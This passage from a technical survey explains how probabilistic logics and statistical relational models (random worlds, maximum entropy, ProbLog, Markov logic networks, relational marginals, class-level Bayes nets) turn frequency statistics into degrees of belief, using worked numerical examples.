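Entropy is highest when all the types are equally common. The number of worlds with given proportions grows roughly as e^(N × H), so in a large domain a small difference in entropy makes a large difference in the number of worlds. Nearly all the worlds that fit the knowledge base therefore have proportions close to the ones with the highest entropy it allows, and we can find those proportions and apply direct inference to them. Choosing the distribution with the highest entropy is known as the principle of maximum entropy. People usually defend it on the grounds that it adds the least information to what they know, but counting worlds also supports it.

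Suppose that 10% of animals are birds, that 20% of birds are black, and that Clyde is an animal. Among 100 animals, there are ten birds, two of them black. The knowledge base does not restrict the other 90 animals. There are about 27 million times as many ways to choose 45 black animals from the 90 as there are to choose 18, which would match the 20% rate among birds. So about half of the other animals are black in nearly all worlds, and the degree of belief that Clyde is black is

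0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47.

Bacchus and colleagues use this example to show that maximum entropy does not always make properties independent. If being black were independent of being a bird, the answer would be 0.2. The method does make properties independent when nothing in the knowledge base connects them. For example, if 25% of patients have blue eyes, the degree of belief that Eric has both blue eyes and hepatitis is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

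Maximum entropy also shows why Fred's probability came out too low. If we drop the claim that Fred is the only person in both classes and enter just the 15% and the 9%, the highest-entropy proportions have about 26% of the whole population getting heart disease, and Fred's probability is about 0.05, still lower than both rates. If the doctor adds that 5% of the population get heart disease, Fred's probability becomes 0.25. This matches Pollock's result because the highest-entropy proportions satisfy the independence assumptions behind Pollock's formula. The bad answer came from leaving out the population rate, which any doctor would know, so the method used 26% instead of 5%.

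The same pull towards one half occurs when the statistics are ranges. If 70% to 80% of birds chirp and 0% to 99% of magpies do, the degree of belief that Tweety the magpie chirps is 0.7, the value in the birds' range closest to one half. It stays at 0.7 if the magpies' upper limit is lowered to 79%, which avoids the sudden jump that Kyburg's strength rule produced. But the data give no reason to prefer 0.7 to 0.75.

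The maximum entropy shortcut does not extend to relations. A single relation, such as "x infected y", can hold or fail for each of N² pairs, which gives 2^(N²) possibilities. This number grows much faster than the e^(N × H) that comes from properties. Grove and colleagues suspect that maximum entropy has no useful role once the knowledge base contains a relation. They also report that, with a relation in the vocabulary, no program can decide in general whether the limit exists. The theorems on direct inference still hold. If elephants typically like zookeepers but typically dislike one particular keeper, it follows from the method that Clyde the elephant dislikes that keeper and likes another one.

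### Changing the vocabulary

If the only property in the vocabulary is "white" and the knowledge base is empty, the degree of belief that an object is white is 1/2. If we add "red" and "blue" and state that everything that isn't white is one or the other, it drops to 1/3, even though we have learned nothing about the object. The drop comes from the statement linking the new words to "white". Adding the words alone would not change the degree of belief, because it multiplies the number of worlds where the object is white and the total number of worlds by the same factor.

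In a less artificial example, we know that half of all birds fly and nothing about an individual called Opus. If the vocabulary has the properties "bird" and "flies", the degree of belief that Opus is a bird is 1/2. If it has "bird" and "flying bird" instead, there are three types of individual (flying birds, other birds and everything else), all equally common in most worlds, so the degree of belief becomes 2/3. But if we know that Tweety is a bird, the degree of belief that Tweety flies is 1/2 in both vocabularies.

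Halpern and Koller proved in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference* that if a method's answers never depend on the representation and it ignores irrelevant information, it can reach essentially only conclusions that follow logically. "At least 90% of birds fly" does not logically imply any useful claim about red birds. So anyone who wants to ignore Eric's height has to accept some dependence on the vocabulary. Halpern and Koller's compromise is to require the same answers only under a limited class of changes, which includes replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green" but not replacing "red" with "sparrow".

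This is a good defence against the charge that random worlds is unusually arbitrary. It is also reassuring that its answers tend to be stable when the knowledge base contains a relevant statistic, as with Tweety, and unstable when it doesn't, as with Opus. But relevant statistics don't always make the answer stable. Fred's doctor had two, and the answer still depended on a default guess about the wider population.

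### Ninety flying birds and no lesson

The method's most serious failure is that it does not learn from samples. If the knowledge base contains no statistics and we watch 90 of 100 birds fly, the degree of belief that the next bird flies is still 1/2. Carnap had found the same flaw in equal weights.

Someone who gives all worlds equal weight starts out almost certain that, of 10,000 birds, between 48% and 52% fly. Bacchus and colleagues admit that this bias towards one half is not always reasonable, since someone who knows nothing about birds has no grounds for preferring one half to one third.

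Suppose we mark the birds we watched with a property "sampled" and add the statistic that 90% of sampled birds fly. This does not help, because the method treats sampled and unsampled birds as two unrelated populations, and the degree of belief that an unsampled bird flies stays at 1/2. If we don't know whether Tweety was in the sample, the answer is about 0.66, a mixture of 0.9 and 0.5 that does not reflect how good the sample was.

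The user could decide that the sample is typical and enter "approximately 90% of birds fly" as a known statistic. Direct inference then gives a probability of 0.9 that Tweety flies, but the user, rather than the method, has learned from the sample. A more cautious user could enter a degree of belief, such as 0.9 that approximately 90% of birds fly. This statement isn't true or false in any single world, so the method has to adjust the weights of the worlds to fit it. If we scale up the worlds where about 90% of birds fly until their total weight is 0.9, and scale down the rest, where about half of birds fly, Tweety flies with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. In *Generating New Beliefs from Old*, Bacchus, Grove and colleagues (1994) compared several techniques for adjusting the weights and found that they all give the same answer for random worlds.

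The other solution is to change the initial weights. In 1992, Bacchus, Grove, Halpern and Koller compared three ways of being indifferent, which differ in the basic situations they treat as equally likely. One, the random-propensities method, gives birds an unknown propensity to fly and initially treats every value as equally likely. Seeing birds fly is then evidence about the propensity, and predictions follow Laplace's rule of succession. The method still supports direct inference, gives priority to more specific information and ignores irrelevant facts.

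| Question | Random worlds | Random propensities |
|---|---|---|
| Does Eric have hepatitis, if 80% of jaundiced patients do? | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Does the next bird fly, after 90 of 100 did? | 0.5 | 0.892 |
| Is an animal that isn't a giraffe tall, if all giraffes are tall? | 0.5 | close to 1 |

The last row shows the new problem, which is that random propensities learns too readily. Given only that all giraffes are tall, it implies that almost everything is tall, because it treats giraffes as a representative sample of everything. A tall giraffe should be strong evidence about the height of other giraffes but weak evidence about the height of mice. No set of initial weights can get this right without information about which groups resemble each other, and the user has to supply that information.

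Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2016), in *A First-Order Logic of Probability and Only Knowing in Unbounded Domains*, avoid choosing initial weights. Their logic has an operator for "this is all I know" and keeps every distribution over worlds that fits the knowledge base. A person believes a statement to degree r only if all of those distributions give it probability r. Suppose someone knows only that Ann or Ben is ill. Under random worlds, the probability that Ann is ill is 2/3, because she is ill in two of the three remaining worlds. In the logic of Belle and colleagues, it doesn't follow that this probability is above zero. If the person also believes to degree 0.3 that Ann is ill, it follows that they believe to degree 0.7 that only Ben is ill.

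These conclusions don't depend on a default guess, and because the domain can be infinite, they don't require limits that might not exist. But the logic cannot express proportions, so "80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis" cannot go into the knowledge base as a statistic. If the knowledge base doesn't determine a probability, the logic doesn't supply one, and a doctor who has to choose a treatment has no number to use.

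## What do the numbers in a statistical relational model mean?

A statistical relational model would always give a doctor a probability, because its rules determine a single probability distribution over possible worlds for any domain. People build such models to learn general rules from data about linked individuals and apply them to new individuals. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this with invented grades in its section *Statistical Relational Artificial Intelligence*.

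| | Course 1 | Course 2 | Course 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | A | B | |
| Student 2 | C | | B |
| Student 3 | | B | |
| Student 4 | | | B |

The textbook's model gives student 3 a 49% chance of an A in a fourth course and student 4 a 26% chance, although each has only one grade, a B from a course in which everybody got a B. The model assumes that each student is able with probability 0.5, that each course is hard with probability 0.5, and that grades depend on both ability and difficulty. Student 1 did better than student 2 in course 1, so student 1 is probably abler. Student 1 got a B in course 2 and student 2 got a B in course 3, so course 2 is probably harder. Student 3 took course 2 and student 4 took course 3, so student 3's B is stronger evidence of ability.

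The students' names carry no information here, so a method that looks for patterns in them would learn nothing. Kersting, Natarajan and Poole (2011) point out in *Statistical Relational AI* that generalisation depends on the relationships among individuals. The rules mention nobody by name, so the same ten numbers work for any class, and the model treats the students as exchangeable until it has data about them.

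To apply the rules to a particular domain, a program grounds them, which means replacing the variables with every combination of individuals. Four students and four courses give four statements about ability, four about difficulty and 16 about grades. The database about a computer science department used in *Markov logic networks* (Richardson and Domingos, 2006) had 4,106,841 possible ground statements, of which 3,380 were true.

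### One coin per bird

Many systems write their rules as logic programs with probabilities attached. In the language ProbLog, the rule

0.9::flies(X) :- bird(X)

means roughly "if X is a bird, then X flies, with probability 0.9". The distribution semantics, which Taisuke Sato introduced in 1995, makes this precise by putting all the randomness into independent facts. The rule is shorthand for an ordinary logical rule plus one random fact per bird, which works like a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9. A bird flies if its coin lands heads, and logic settles everything else. The probability of a world, as *Symbolic Parameter Learning in Probabilistic Answer Set Programming* (2024) gives it, is

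P(world) = product of p for every fact that is present × product of (1 − p) for every fact that is absent.

With ten birds, there are 2^10 = 1,024 worlds. The probability that exactly nine birds fly is 10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.39, that all ten fly is 0.35, and that eight or fewer fly is 0.26. So someone who adopts this program thinks the share of flying birds is probably not 90%.

A small change to the program makes 90% impossible. Suppose we replace the rule with the random fact 0.9::species_flies and the ordinary rule

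flies(X) :- bird(X), species_flies.

The random fact has no variable, so the program makes one random choice for the whole flock, and either all ten birds fly or none do. Each bird still flies with probability 0.9. The two programs describe agents A and B, who gave each bird the same probability of flying but had different beliefs about the proportion of birds that fly.

The number on a rule can also differ from the probability of its conclusion given its condition. In an example from Weitkämper, each infected contact has a 10% chance of infecting a person. Grounding the rule produces a separate coin flip for each contact, so a person with three infected contacts is infected with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. The 0.1 is the probability that one infected contact would be enough on its own to infect the person. This way of combining several possible causes is called noisy-or.

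### What a weight of ln 9 means

Markov logic networks, which Richardson and Domingos introduced, attach weights to formulas of first-order logic. A world that violates a formula becomes less probable instead of impossible. The probability of a world is

P(world) = (1/Z) exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …),

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ is the number of its groundings that are true in that world, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

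Suppose the only formula is "x flies", with weight ln 9, or about 2.2. Each flying bird then multiplies the probability of a world by e^(ln 9) = 9. The odds that a given bird flies are 9 to 1, whatever the other birds do, so the probability is 0.9. The program with one coin per bird defines the same distribution.

Suppose the weight is instead on "if x is a bird, then x flies", and there is a single individual. Of the four possible worlds, only the one with a flightless bird violates the formula. The other three are each nine times as probable, so the four probabilities are 9/28, 9/28, 9/28 and 1/28. Given that the individual is a bird, it flies with probability 0.9. But the formula is true with probability 27/28, or about 0.96, and the individual is a bird with probability only 10/28, or about 0.36, compared with 0.5 without the formula. The formula was meant to describe whether birds fly,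 but it also makes birds less probable, because only birds can violate it. Richardson and Domingos recommend adding each property as a separate formula, whose weight can roughly control how common the property is.

Formulas that link several individuals are harder to interpret. Suppose we know which birds are the parents of which, and the only formula is "if x is a parent of y, then x flies exactly if y flies", with weight ln 9. Call a parent and chick a match if both fly or neither does. In a family with two parents, the probability that a given parent and chick match depends on the number of chicks:

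| Chicks in the family | Probability that a given parent and chick match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.965 |
| 3 | 0.983 |

These are also the probabilities that a chick flies given that its father does, and the expected shares of matching pairs. The weight is the same in every row, so it can't be any of these quantities.

Richardson and Domingos describe a weight as the log odds between a world where the formula is true and one where it is false, "other things being equal". With one chick, other things can stay equal, because changing whether the father flies changes his match with the chick but not the mother's. With two chicks, the number of mismatches among the four parent–chick pairs is always even, so a mismatch never occurs alone. Each mismatch therefore lowers a world's probability by more than a factor of nine. Kersting and colleagues conclude that such weights are often very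 difficult to interpret.

Weights do have a clear meaning in one limiting case. Richardson and Domingos show that if every formula has the same weight and that weight grows without limit, the worlds that satisfy every formula become equally probable and the probability of every other world goes to zero. This is the random-worlds method applied to a knowledge base without statistics.

### Bayesian networks as templates

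A Bayesian network is a set of statements joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each statement has a probability given the statements whose arrows lead directly to it, and the probability of a world is the product of these conditional probabilities. An ordinary Bayesian network covers a fixed list of statements. In Kersting and De Raedt's example of inherited height, every family would therefore need its own network, even though in all families a child's height varies around the average of the parents' heights.

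A lifted Bayesian network is a template that produces a network for any domain. The grades model is one, and it is simple because each grade depends on exactly one student and one course. Illness is more complicated, since people have different numbers of contacts. Relational logistic regression handles this by counting. The probability that individual a has property Q is

P(Q(a)) = sigmoid(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …), with sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

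where nᵢ is the number of true groundings of formula i that concern a. Suppose a formula that is always true, and so counts once, has weight −ln 9, and "x is a contact of a, and x carries the disease" has weight ln 3. A person without carriers among their contacts then has odds of 1 to 9 of falling ill, and each carrier triples the odds.

| Carriers among a person's contacts | Probability of falling ill |
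|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 |

The formula looks like the one for Markov logic, but it gives the conditional probability directly, so these figures hold whatever else we add to the model about the consequences of illness. Kersting and colleagues count this as the main advantage of networks with arrows, since users can understand each part separately. The drawback is that these networks can't contain loops. The rule "friends of friends are friends" creates loops because it makes one friendship depend on others, which in turn depend on it. Such rules are far easier to handle in Markov logic.

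### Probabilities on worlds or on individuals?

All three families assign a probability to each possible world, so they are Type 2 in Halpern's classification. Schulte (2012) says the same of most work in the field, including Markov logic networks, in *Marginal Probabilities for Instances and Classes*.

Stochastic logic programs are the best-known exception. They also consist of rules with numbers, but each number is the probability of choosing that rule while searching for a proof. In a complete program, the numbers on the rules for the same predicate sum to 1. The probability of an answer is

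P(answer) = (1/Z) × sum, over all proofs of the answer, of the product of the numbers on the rules used,

where Z is the total for all successful proofs. Take the two urns from Halpern's Type 1 logic, one holding a single black ball and the other nine white ones. Two rules, each with the number 1/2, choose the urn, and further rules choose a ball from it. The program then returns the black ball with probability 1/2 and each white ball with probability 1/18. These ten probabilities sum to 1, because every run draws one ball. The ten probabilities in the bird program sum to 9, because any number of birds can fly in the same world.

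*A Behavioral Comparison of Some Probabilistic Logic Models*, by Muggleton and Chen, classifies four systems, and Schulte and Weitkämper added others to the classification.

| System | What the probabilities are spread over | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic logic programs (distribution semantics) | Possible worlds | 2 |
| Markov logic networks | Possible worlds | 2 |
| Bayesian logic programs, probabilistic relational models, relational logistic regression | Possible worlds | 2 |
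| Stochastic logic programs | Answers to a query | 1 |
| Getoor's "statistical relational models" | Combinations of rows in a database | 1 |
| Bayesian networks with class-based semantics | Randomly chosen individuals | 1 |

(Lise Getoor and her co-workers used "statistical relational model" as the name of one particular system, which estimates the share of row combinations that satisfy a database query. Most authors now use the phrase, or something close to it, for the whole field.)

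The last row shows that the same diagram can have either meaning. In the grounded reading, an arrow from "X is able" to "X's grade in C" stands for many arrows, one for each pair of student and course. In the class-based reading, X and C are a student and a course drawn at random, and the network describes percentages.

Stochastic logic programs fit Type 1 less neatly. Muggleton and Chen treat the set of all ground statements as the domain, so the "individuals" are statements such as "the black ball is drawn". The probability 1/2 for the black ball isn't a proportion of anything in the urns. Muggleton and Chen also give translations between stochastic logic programs and Bayesian logic programs that preserve the probabilities of suitable queries. A system's type therefore affects how we should read its numbers more than what it can compute.

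### How the frequencies get in

The numbers in a Type 2 model usually come from counts. If 90 of 100 observed birds flew, the probability of those observations under the one-coin-per-bird program is p⁹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is highest at p = 0.9. Weitkämper notes that in models with arrows and complete data, we can set each conditional probability to the matching frequency in the data. This is direct inference, with the rule's condition as the reference class. Someone who writes 0.9::flies(X) :- bird(X) has chosen "birds" as the reference class over "ostriches" or "birds with broken wings", perhaps without noticing.

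Learning in Markov logic adjusts the weights until the expected number of true groundings of each formula equals the number in the data. If 90% of the birds in the data fly, the weight of "x flies" ends at ln 9. For the formula about parents and chicks, suppose the data consist of many families with two parents and two chicks each, and 90% of the parent–chick pairs match. The weight then has to be about 1.6, or ln 4.9, because ln 9 would make 96.5% of the pairs match. Among all distributions whose expected counts match the data, the fitted one has the maximum entropy.

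The exact method of fitting the weights makes the expected counts equal the observed ones, but Richardson and Domingos found it too slow. They instead used an approximation that scores how well the model predicts each ground statement given all the others, and under it the two counts need not match. Weights fitted to a population of one size can also give badly wrong probabilities in a larger one.

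Schulte argues that a model should pass a simple test: when we know only which class an individual belongs to, the model's answer should agree with direct inference. One of his arguments is that, if a model must give all birds the same probability, the share of birds that fly is the choice that predicts the data best. Models can fail the test even when their parts come from accurate counts. In his example, half of all students are clever, each of two students takes a given course with probability 1/2, and a course is difficult exactly if at least one clever student takes it. A course with one student is difficult with probability 1/2, and a course with two is difficult with probability 3/4. The modeller also has to choose a value d for courses that nobody takes, and the overall probability is

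(1/4) × d + (1/2) × (1/2) + (1/4) × (3/4).

If half of all courses are difficult, only d = 1/4 gives the right answer. The seemingly neutral choice d = 1/2 gives 0.56. Averaging the students' influences would have passed the test without any adjustment.

Schulte left open whether Markov logic networks pass this test, but in one case they do. Suppose we have exactly fitted a network that includes the formula "x flies" and names no individuals. The expected proportion of flying birds then equals the observed proportion. Because the network names no individuals, every bird has the same probability of flying, so that probability must equal the observed proportion. This holds only for a domain of the same size as the one used in fitting.

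### Is a degree of belief what the modeller meant?

Kersting and colleagues defend the Type 2 reading by arguing that an agent never meets a generic event. It has to decide what to do about a particular patient or student, using only its own observations and beliefs. Another reason to favour this reading is that a distribution over worlds already contains beliefs about proportions. For example, the program with one coin per bird gives probability 0.74 to at least nine of the ten birds flying, which we get by adding the probabilities of the worlds where this happens.

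Belle (2023), in *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, objects that this reading is often not what the modeller meant. In his example, a modeller attaches 4/5 to the rule "friends of smokers smoke", presumably after observing that it is true of 80% of the population. Read as a probability over worlds, 4/5 is instead the probability that the rule has no exceptions. Attaching 0.9 to the whole sentence "all birds fly" caused the same problem.

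This criticism is right about logics that attach a probability to a whole "for every" sentence, but ProbLog and Markov logic ground the rule first, making a separate copy for each smoker and friend. If there are ten separate pairs and the rule holds for each independently with probability 0.8, it holds for all ten with probability only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11. The expected share of friends who smoke is 80%, which is much closer to what the modeller observed.

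The probability in a rule is not the same as a proportion, and the difference matters when the modeller knows the proportion. Suppose we know that exactly nine of ten birds fly, and we have seen nine of them fly. The tenth bird cannot fly, but the rule 0.9::flies(X) :- bird(X) still gives it a 0.9 probability of flying. In Markov logic, we could fix this by adding a hard formula stating that exactly one bird doesn't fly. That model would be correct for these ten birds, but it would imply that 95% of a flock of twenty fly.

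## How can a model of belief be made to match given frequencies on average?

The hard formula "exactly one bird doesn't fly" gives the right proportion for ten birds but the wrong one for twenty. To get the same percentage in every flock, a modeller can put that percentage into the model as a condition on the expected number of flying birds. For example, the statement that 60% of birds fly is often written as the conditional (fly(X) | bird(X))[0.6], and the computer scientists Gabriele Kern-Isberner and Matthias Thimm proposed two ways to read it.

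Under their aggregating semantics, a person's beliefs satisfy the conditional if

expected number of flying birds / expected number of birds = 0.6.

Azzolini, Bellodi and Riguzzi, in *Statistical Statements in Probabilistic Logic Programming*, write both counts as sums of single-case probabilities. The numerator is the sum, over all individuals, of the probability that the individual is a bird and flies, and the denominator is the sum of the probability that it is a bird.

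The birds' probabilities of flying must average 0.6, but they can differ from bird to bird. If there are ten birds and Opus certainly can't fly, the other nine must fly with an average probability of 6/9, or about 0.67. Cheeseman's reading gives every bird the same probability, which would contradict what we know about Opus.

The averaging semantics instead takes each individual's probability of flying given that it is a bird, and requires the average of these to be 0.6. The two semantics can differ when we aren't sure which individuals are birds. Suppose Tweety is certainly a bird and flies with probability 0.9, while a distant shape is a bird with probability 0.1 and, if it is one, flies with probability 0.3. The average is (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6, so these beliefs satisfy the averaging semantics. The aggregating semantics uses the ratio of expected counts, which is (0.9 + 0.03)/(1 + 0.1),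 or about 0.85. This is closer to what people mean by a frequency, because something that probably isn't a bird should hardly affect the percentage of birds that fly.

Even so, a ratio of expected counts can differ from the expected proportion. Suppose there are two equally probable worlds, one with a single bird, which flies, and one with nine birds, of which five fly. The expected number of flying birds is three and the expected number of birds is five, so the ratio is 0.6. The expected proportion is (1 + 5/9)/2, or about 0.78. The two agree if the number of birds is known.

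### All or none

Someone might believe, like agent B, that either all ten birds fly or none do, and give these possibilities probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. This person expects six birds to fly, and these beliefs satisfy the conditional under both semantics, but the person is certain that the proportion is not 60%. The conditional restricts only the mean, so it is weaker than the statement "60% of birds fly".

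Here are three sets of beliefs about ten birds. In all of them, each bird flies with probability 0.6. The last column gives each set's entropy, −Σ P(w) ln P(w), summed over the possible worlds w.

| Beliefs | Probability that exactly six fly | Probability that a second bird flies, after seeing one fly | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bird flies independently | 0.25 | 0.60 | 6.73 |
| Exactly six fly, but we don't know which | 1 | 0.56 | 5.35 |
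| All fly or none do | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

A modeller can rule out the third set by adding a condition on pairs. If exactly six of ten birds fly, then both birds fly in 6 × 5 of the 10 × 9 ordered pairs of different birds, which is a third of them. Suppose we require the expected share of such pairs to be 1/3 as well. For exchangeable beliefs, the variance of the proportion is then

0.6 × 0.4/10 + 0.9 × (1/3 − 0.36) = 0.024 − 0.024 = 0,

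so exactly six birds fly in every world with positive probability. For a known number of birds, two conditions on averages can therefore do the work of a condition on each world.

### The least committed beliefs

If the modeller knows only the 60%, many sets of beliefs fit it, and a program that has to answer questions needs one of them. Kern-Isberner and Thimm choose the distribution with the highest entropy, which is the first one in the table.

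We can derive the general answer with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for maximising a quantity under constraints. Let n(w) be the number of flying birds in world w, and let t be the required expected number, here 6. We want to maximise the entropy while the probabilities sum to 1 and the expected value of n is t. With a multiplier for each constraint, λ and ν, the function to maximise is

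L = −Σ P(w) ln P(w) + λ(Σ P(w) n(w) − t) + ν(Σ P(w) − 1).

Setting the derivative with respect to each P(w) to zero gives

−ln P(w) − 1 + λ n(w) + ν = 0, and therefore P(w) = (1/Z) exp(λ n(w)),

where Z again makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the Markov logic network with the single formula "x flies" and weight λ, in which the birds fly independently. The odds of 0.6 to 0.4 require λ = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. With several constraints, the same steps give one weight for each. The exponential function is always positive, so we never have to forbid negative probabilities separately.

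The conditional about birds takes the same form once we rewrite the ratio. "Expected flying birds = 0.6 × expected birds" means that the expected value of

0.4 × (number of flying birds) − 0.6 × (number of flightless birds)

is zero. This expression takes the place of n(w). The solution again has λ = ln 1.5, and an individual we know nothing about is a bird with probability 0.495. If 90% of birds fly, that probability falls to 0.41. The weighted formula "if x is a bird, then x flies" had a similar side effect. Here it arises because a class in which 90% share a property has less entropy than one that divides evenly.

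When the vocabulary contains only properties, each individual's probabilities equal the proportions that the random-worlds method finds by maximum entropy. Fred's probability of heart disease is therefore too low here as well, unless the doctor enters the population rate.

Relations cause less trouble here than they do for random worlds, because we maximise the entropy of a distribution over worlds rather than that of the proportions inside a world. A finite domain has finitely many worlds, whatever relations hold in them, so if any distributions meet the constraints, exactly one of them has the highest entropy.

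Azzolini and colleagues object that maximum entropy is a strong assumption. They prefer to require that the frequency hold in every possible world and to accept a range of probabilities. In a flock of 1,000 birds, maximum entropy makes us almost certain that between 55% and 65% fly, although matching the frequency on average, by itself, allows all of them or none to fly.

### Two routes to the same weights

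To see why a Markov logic network fitted to data has maximum entropy, we only need to check that it meets the same constraints. Fitting maximises the logarithm of the data's probability, which is

w₁n₁(data) + w₂n₂(data) + … − ln Z,

where nᵢ(data) is the number of true groundings of formula i in the data. Z is a sum of exponentials over all worlds, and the derivative of ln Z with respect to wᵢ is the expected number of true groundings. The slope of the log-probability is therefore

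nᵢ(data) − expected nᵢ,

which is zero exactly when the expected count equals the observed one. If six of ten birds fly, the log-probability is 6w − 10 ln(1 + e^w), which is highest at e^w = 1.5, the same weight as before.

Kuželka, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relational Marginal Problems*, prove this duality for general formulas. The maximum entropy problem has one unknown for each world, which is already 1,024 for ten birds. Its dual, an equivalent problem, has one unknown for each constraint and asks for the weights that maximise

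w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … − ln Z,

where the t's are the required expected counts. If the t's come from a database with the same number of individuals, this expression is the log-probability of that database. The saving is smaller than it looks, because computing Z still means summing over all the worlds.

The duality holds only if some distribution meets the constraints and gives every world a positive probability. If all ten observed birds fly, no such distribution exists, and the log-probability keeps rising with the weight without reaching a maximum. The modeller then has to add "all birds fly" as a hard rule or accept a frequency below 100%. The earlier pair condition causes the same problem because it forces most worlds to have probability zero.

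### Frequencies from part of a population

The duality also requires the data and the model to have the same number of individuals, but people often want to model a population from which they have only a sample. Kuželka and colleagues give the example of modelling all of Facebook from some of its users and the friendships among them. They propose estimating frequencies from the sample and using them to solve the maximum entropy problem for a domain of the desired size, rather than reusing weights fitted to the sample.

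The families of birds from the Markov logic example show why. These are the weights that make 90% of parent–chick pairs match in families with two parents:

| Chicks in the family | Weight needed for 90% of pairs to match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 |
| 2 | 1.60 |
| 3 | 1.39 |

A frequency that involves several individuals can be defined in more than one way. Kuželka and colleagues call such frequencies relational marginals and compare two kinds. Suppose Alice and Bob are friends, Bob and Eve are friends, and only Alice smokes. The first kind of frequency for the formula "if X and Y are friends, then Y smokes" is the fraction of pairs of people for which it holds in both directions. It does so only for Alice and Eve, who aren't friends, so the frequency is 1/3. The second kind is the fraction of ordered pairs of different people for which the formula holds. It holds for Alice and Eve in either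 order, and also when X is Bob and Y is Alice. That is three of the six ordered pairs, so the frequency is 1/2.

The second method leads exactly to Markov logic, as long as different variables always stand for different individuals. The first leads to the same exponential form with a different count in the exponent. Kuželka and colleagues think the first is easier to explain to non-specialists, because it defines a formula's frequency as the share of small groups in which the formula is true.

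Some frequencies from a sample are impossible in a larger population. In an example from Kuželka and colleagues, a network has one red, one green and one blue member, so every pair differs in colour, and every pair is connected. With a fourth member, either two members share a colour, or someone has none of the three colours, or some pair is unconnected. Simpler statistics can fail as well. If six birds in a sample of ten fly, the frequency of flying is 60% for single birds, and both birds fly in 1/3 of pairs. To match both frequencies on average in a flock of twenty, the proportion of birds that fly would need a variance of 0.012 − 0.025. A variance can't be negative, so no beliefs satisfy both conditions.

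Kuželka and colleagues adjust the frequencies by copying the sample. Each individual gets several copies, and the copies of two individuals are related whenever the originals were. Copies of the same individual have no relations with one another. The resulting frequencies are certainly possible at the enlarged size, because the enlarged sample has them, but they differ slightly from the originals. In a chain where the first member points to the second and the second to the third, two of the three pairs have a link. With two copies of each member, 8 of 15 pairs do, so the share falls from 0.67 to 0.53.

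This distortion shrinks quickly as samples grow. For a formula about k individuals and a sample of m, it is at most 1 − ((m − k + 1)/m)^(k−1), which is 1/m for pairs. If the researchers draw the sample uniformly at random from the population, the expected error of the estimate is at most this amount plus

√((1 + 2 ln 2) / (4 × ⌊m/k⌋)),

where ⌊m/k⌋ is m/k rounded down. For pairs in a sample of 1,000 people, the total is about 0.036. The sample contains almost half a million pairs, but the formula treats it as only 500 observations, the number of pairs that share no member. One very sociable person affects 999 pairs at once, so the pairs are far from independent. For a formula about four people there are only 250 separate groups, and the bound rises to 0.058. Kuželka and colleagues suggest that this may explain why long formulas are hard to learn.

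The weak point is the assumption that the sample is uniform, which Kuželka and colleagues acknowledge real samples often don't meet. For example, a researcher who collects users by following friendship links will find too many people with many friends, and the bound doesn't cover that case. The method does allow for rules that have no exceptions in the sample but may fail in the larger population. Kuželka and colleagues show how to add a few random links among the copies so that no formula gets a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

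### Networks of percentages

A modeller who wants only the percentages doesn't need possible worlds. *Learning Class-Level Bayes Nets for Relational Data* (2008) uses Bayesian networks for this purpose, and *Modelling relational statistics with Bayes Nets* (Schulte, Khosravi and colleagues, 2013) explains what the networks' probabilities mean. Each variable stands for a random draw from the population, so the probability of "X and Y are friends" is the chance that two people drawn independently are friends.

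In their example, Y is a woman with probability 0.5, and X and Y are friends with probability 0.1. Given that they are friends and Y is a woman, X is a woman with probability 0.7. A woman drinks coffee with probability 0.8. Multiplying along the arrows gives

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.028.

In 2.8% of all pairs of people, both are women, they are friends, and the first drinks coffee. This figure doesn't refer to Anna or Bob. If we grounded the network, Anna's gender would depend on Bob's and Bob's on Anna's. The class-level reading avoids this loop because it doesn't require grounding.

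The network's probabilities are also simple to learn. Schulte and colleagues score a network by the average log-probability it gives to a random draw from the database, and the observed frequencies maximise this score. The difficulty is counting unrelated pairs, since a social network has vastly more pairs of strangers than of friends. Schulte and colleagues find the frequencies for these pairs by subtraction. If X is a woman in 50% of pairs, and a woman who is Y's friend in 20%, then X is a woman who isn't Y's friend in 30%. An algorithm that organises many such subtractions ran 15 to 237 times faster than listing the unrelated pairs.

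They tested the networks on four databases: Mondial (countries and their borders), Hepatitis (patients and their examinations), Financial (data from a 1999 competition) and MovieLens (film ratings). A program generated random questions with one to three conditions, such as what percentage of the actors in dramas are women. For comparison, they used Markov logic networks with formulas from two existing learning algorithms, LSM and LHL. A Markov logic network describes named individuals, so they added a new individual to each model and used the probability for that individual as the model's estimate of the percentage. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

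| Database | Class-level network | Markov logic (LSM) | Markov logic (LHL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mondial | 0.9 | 8.6 | 10.5 |
| Hepatitis | 0.8 | 11.2 | 13.2 |
| Financial | 0.9 | 9.1 | did not finish |
| MovieLens | 0.6 | 14.2 | did not finish |

The class-level networks are much better at this task, which they were built for. They were learned and tested on the same full database, so their small errors show that they summarise that data well, but not that they predict new data. The large errors for Markov logic are harder to interpret, but they probably come from approximate fitting or missing formulas rather than from the use of possible worlds, because an exactly fitted Markov logic network reproduces the frequencies of its own formulas.

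Schulte and colleagues also estimated the networks' parameters from random parts of each database and compared them with the values from the whole database. Three quarters of the errors were below 10 percentage points on Mondial, the worst case, and below 5 on the other databases. This supports estimating class-level frequencies from samples, at least when the samples consist of randomly drawn individuals and include every link among them.

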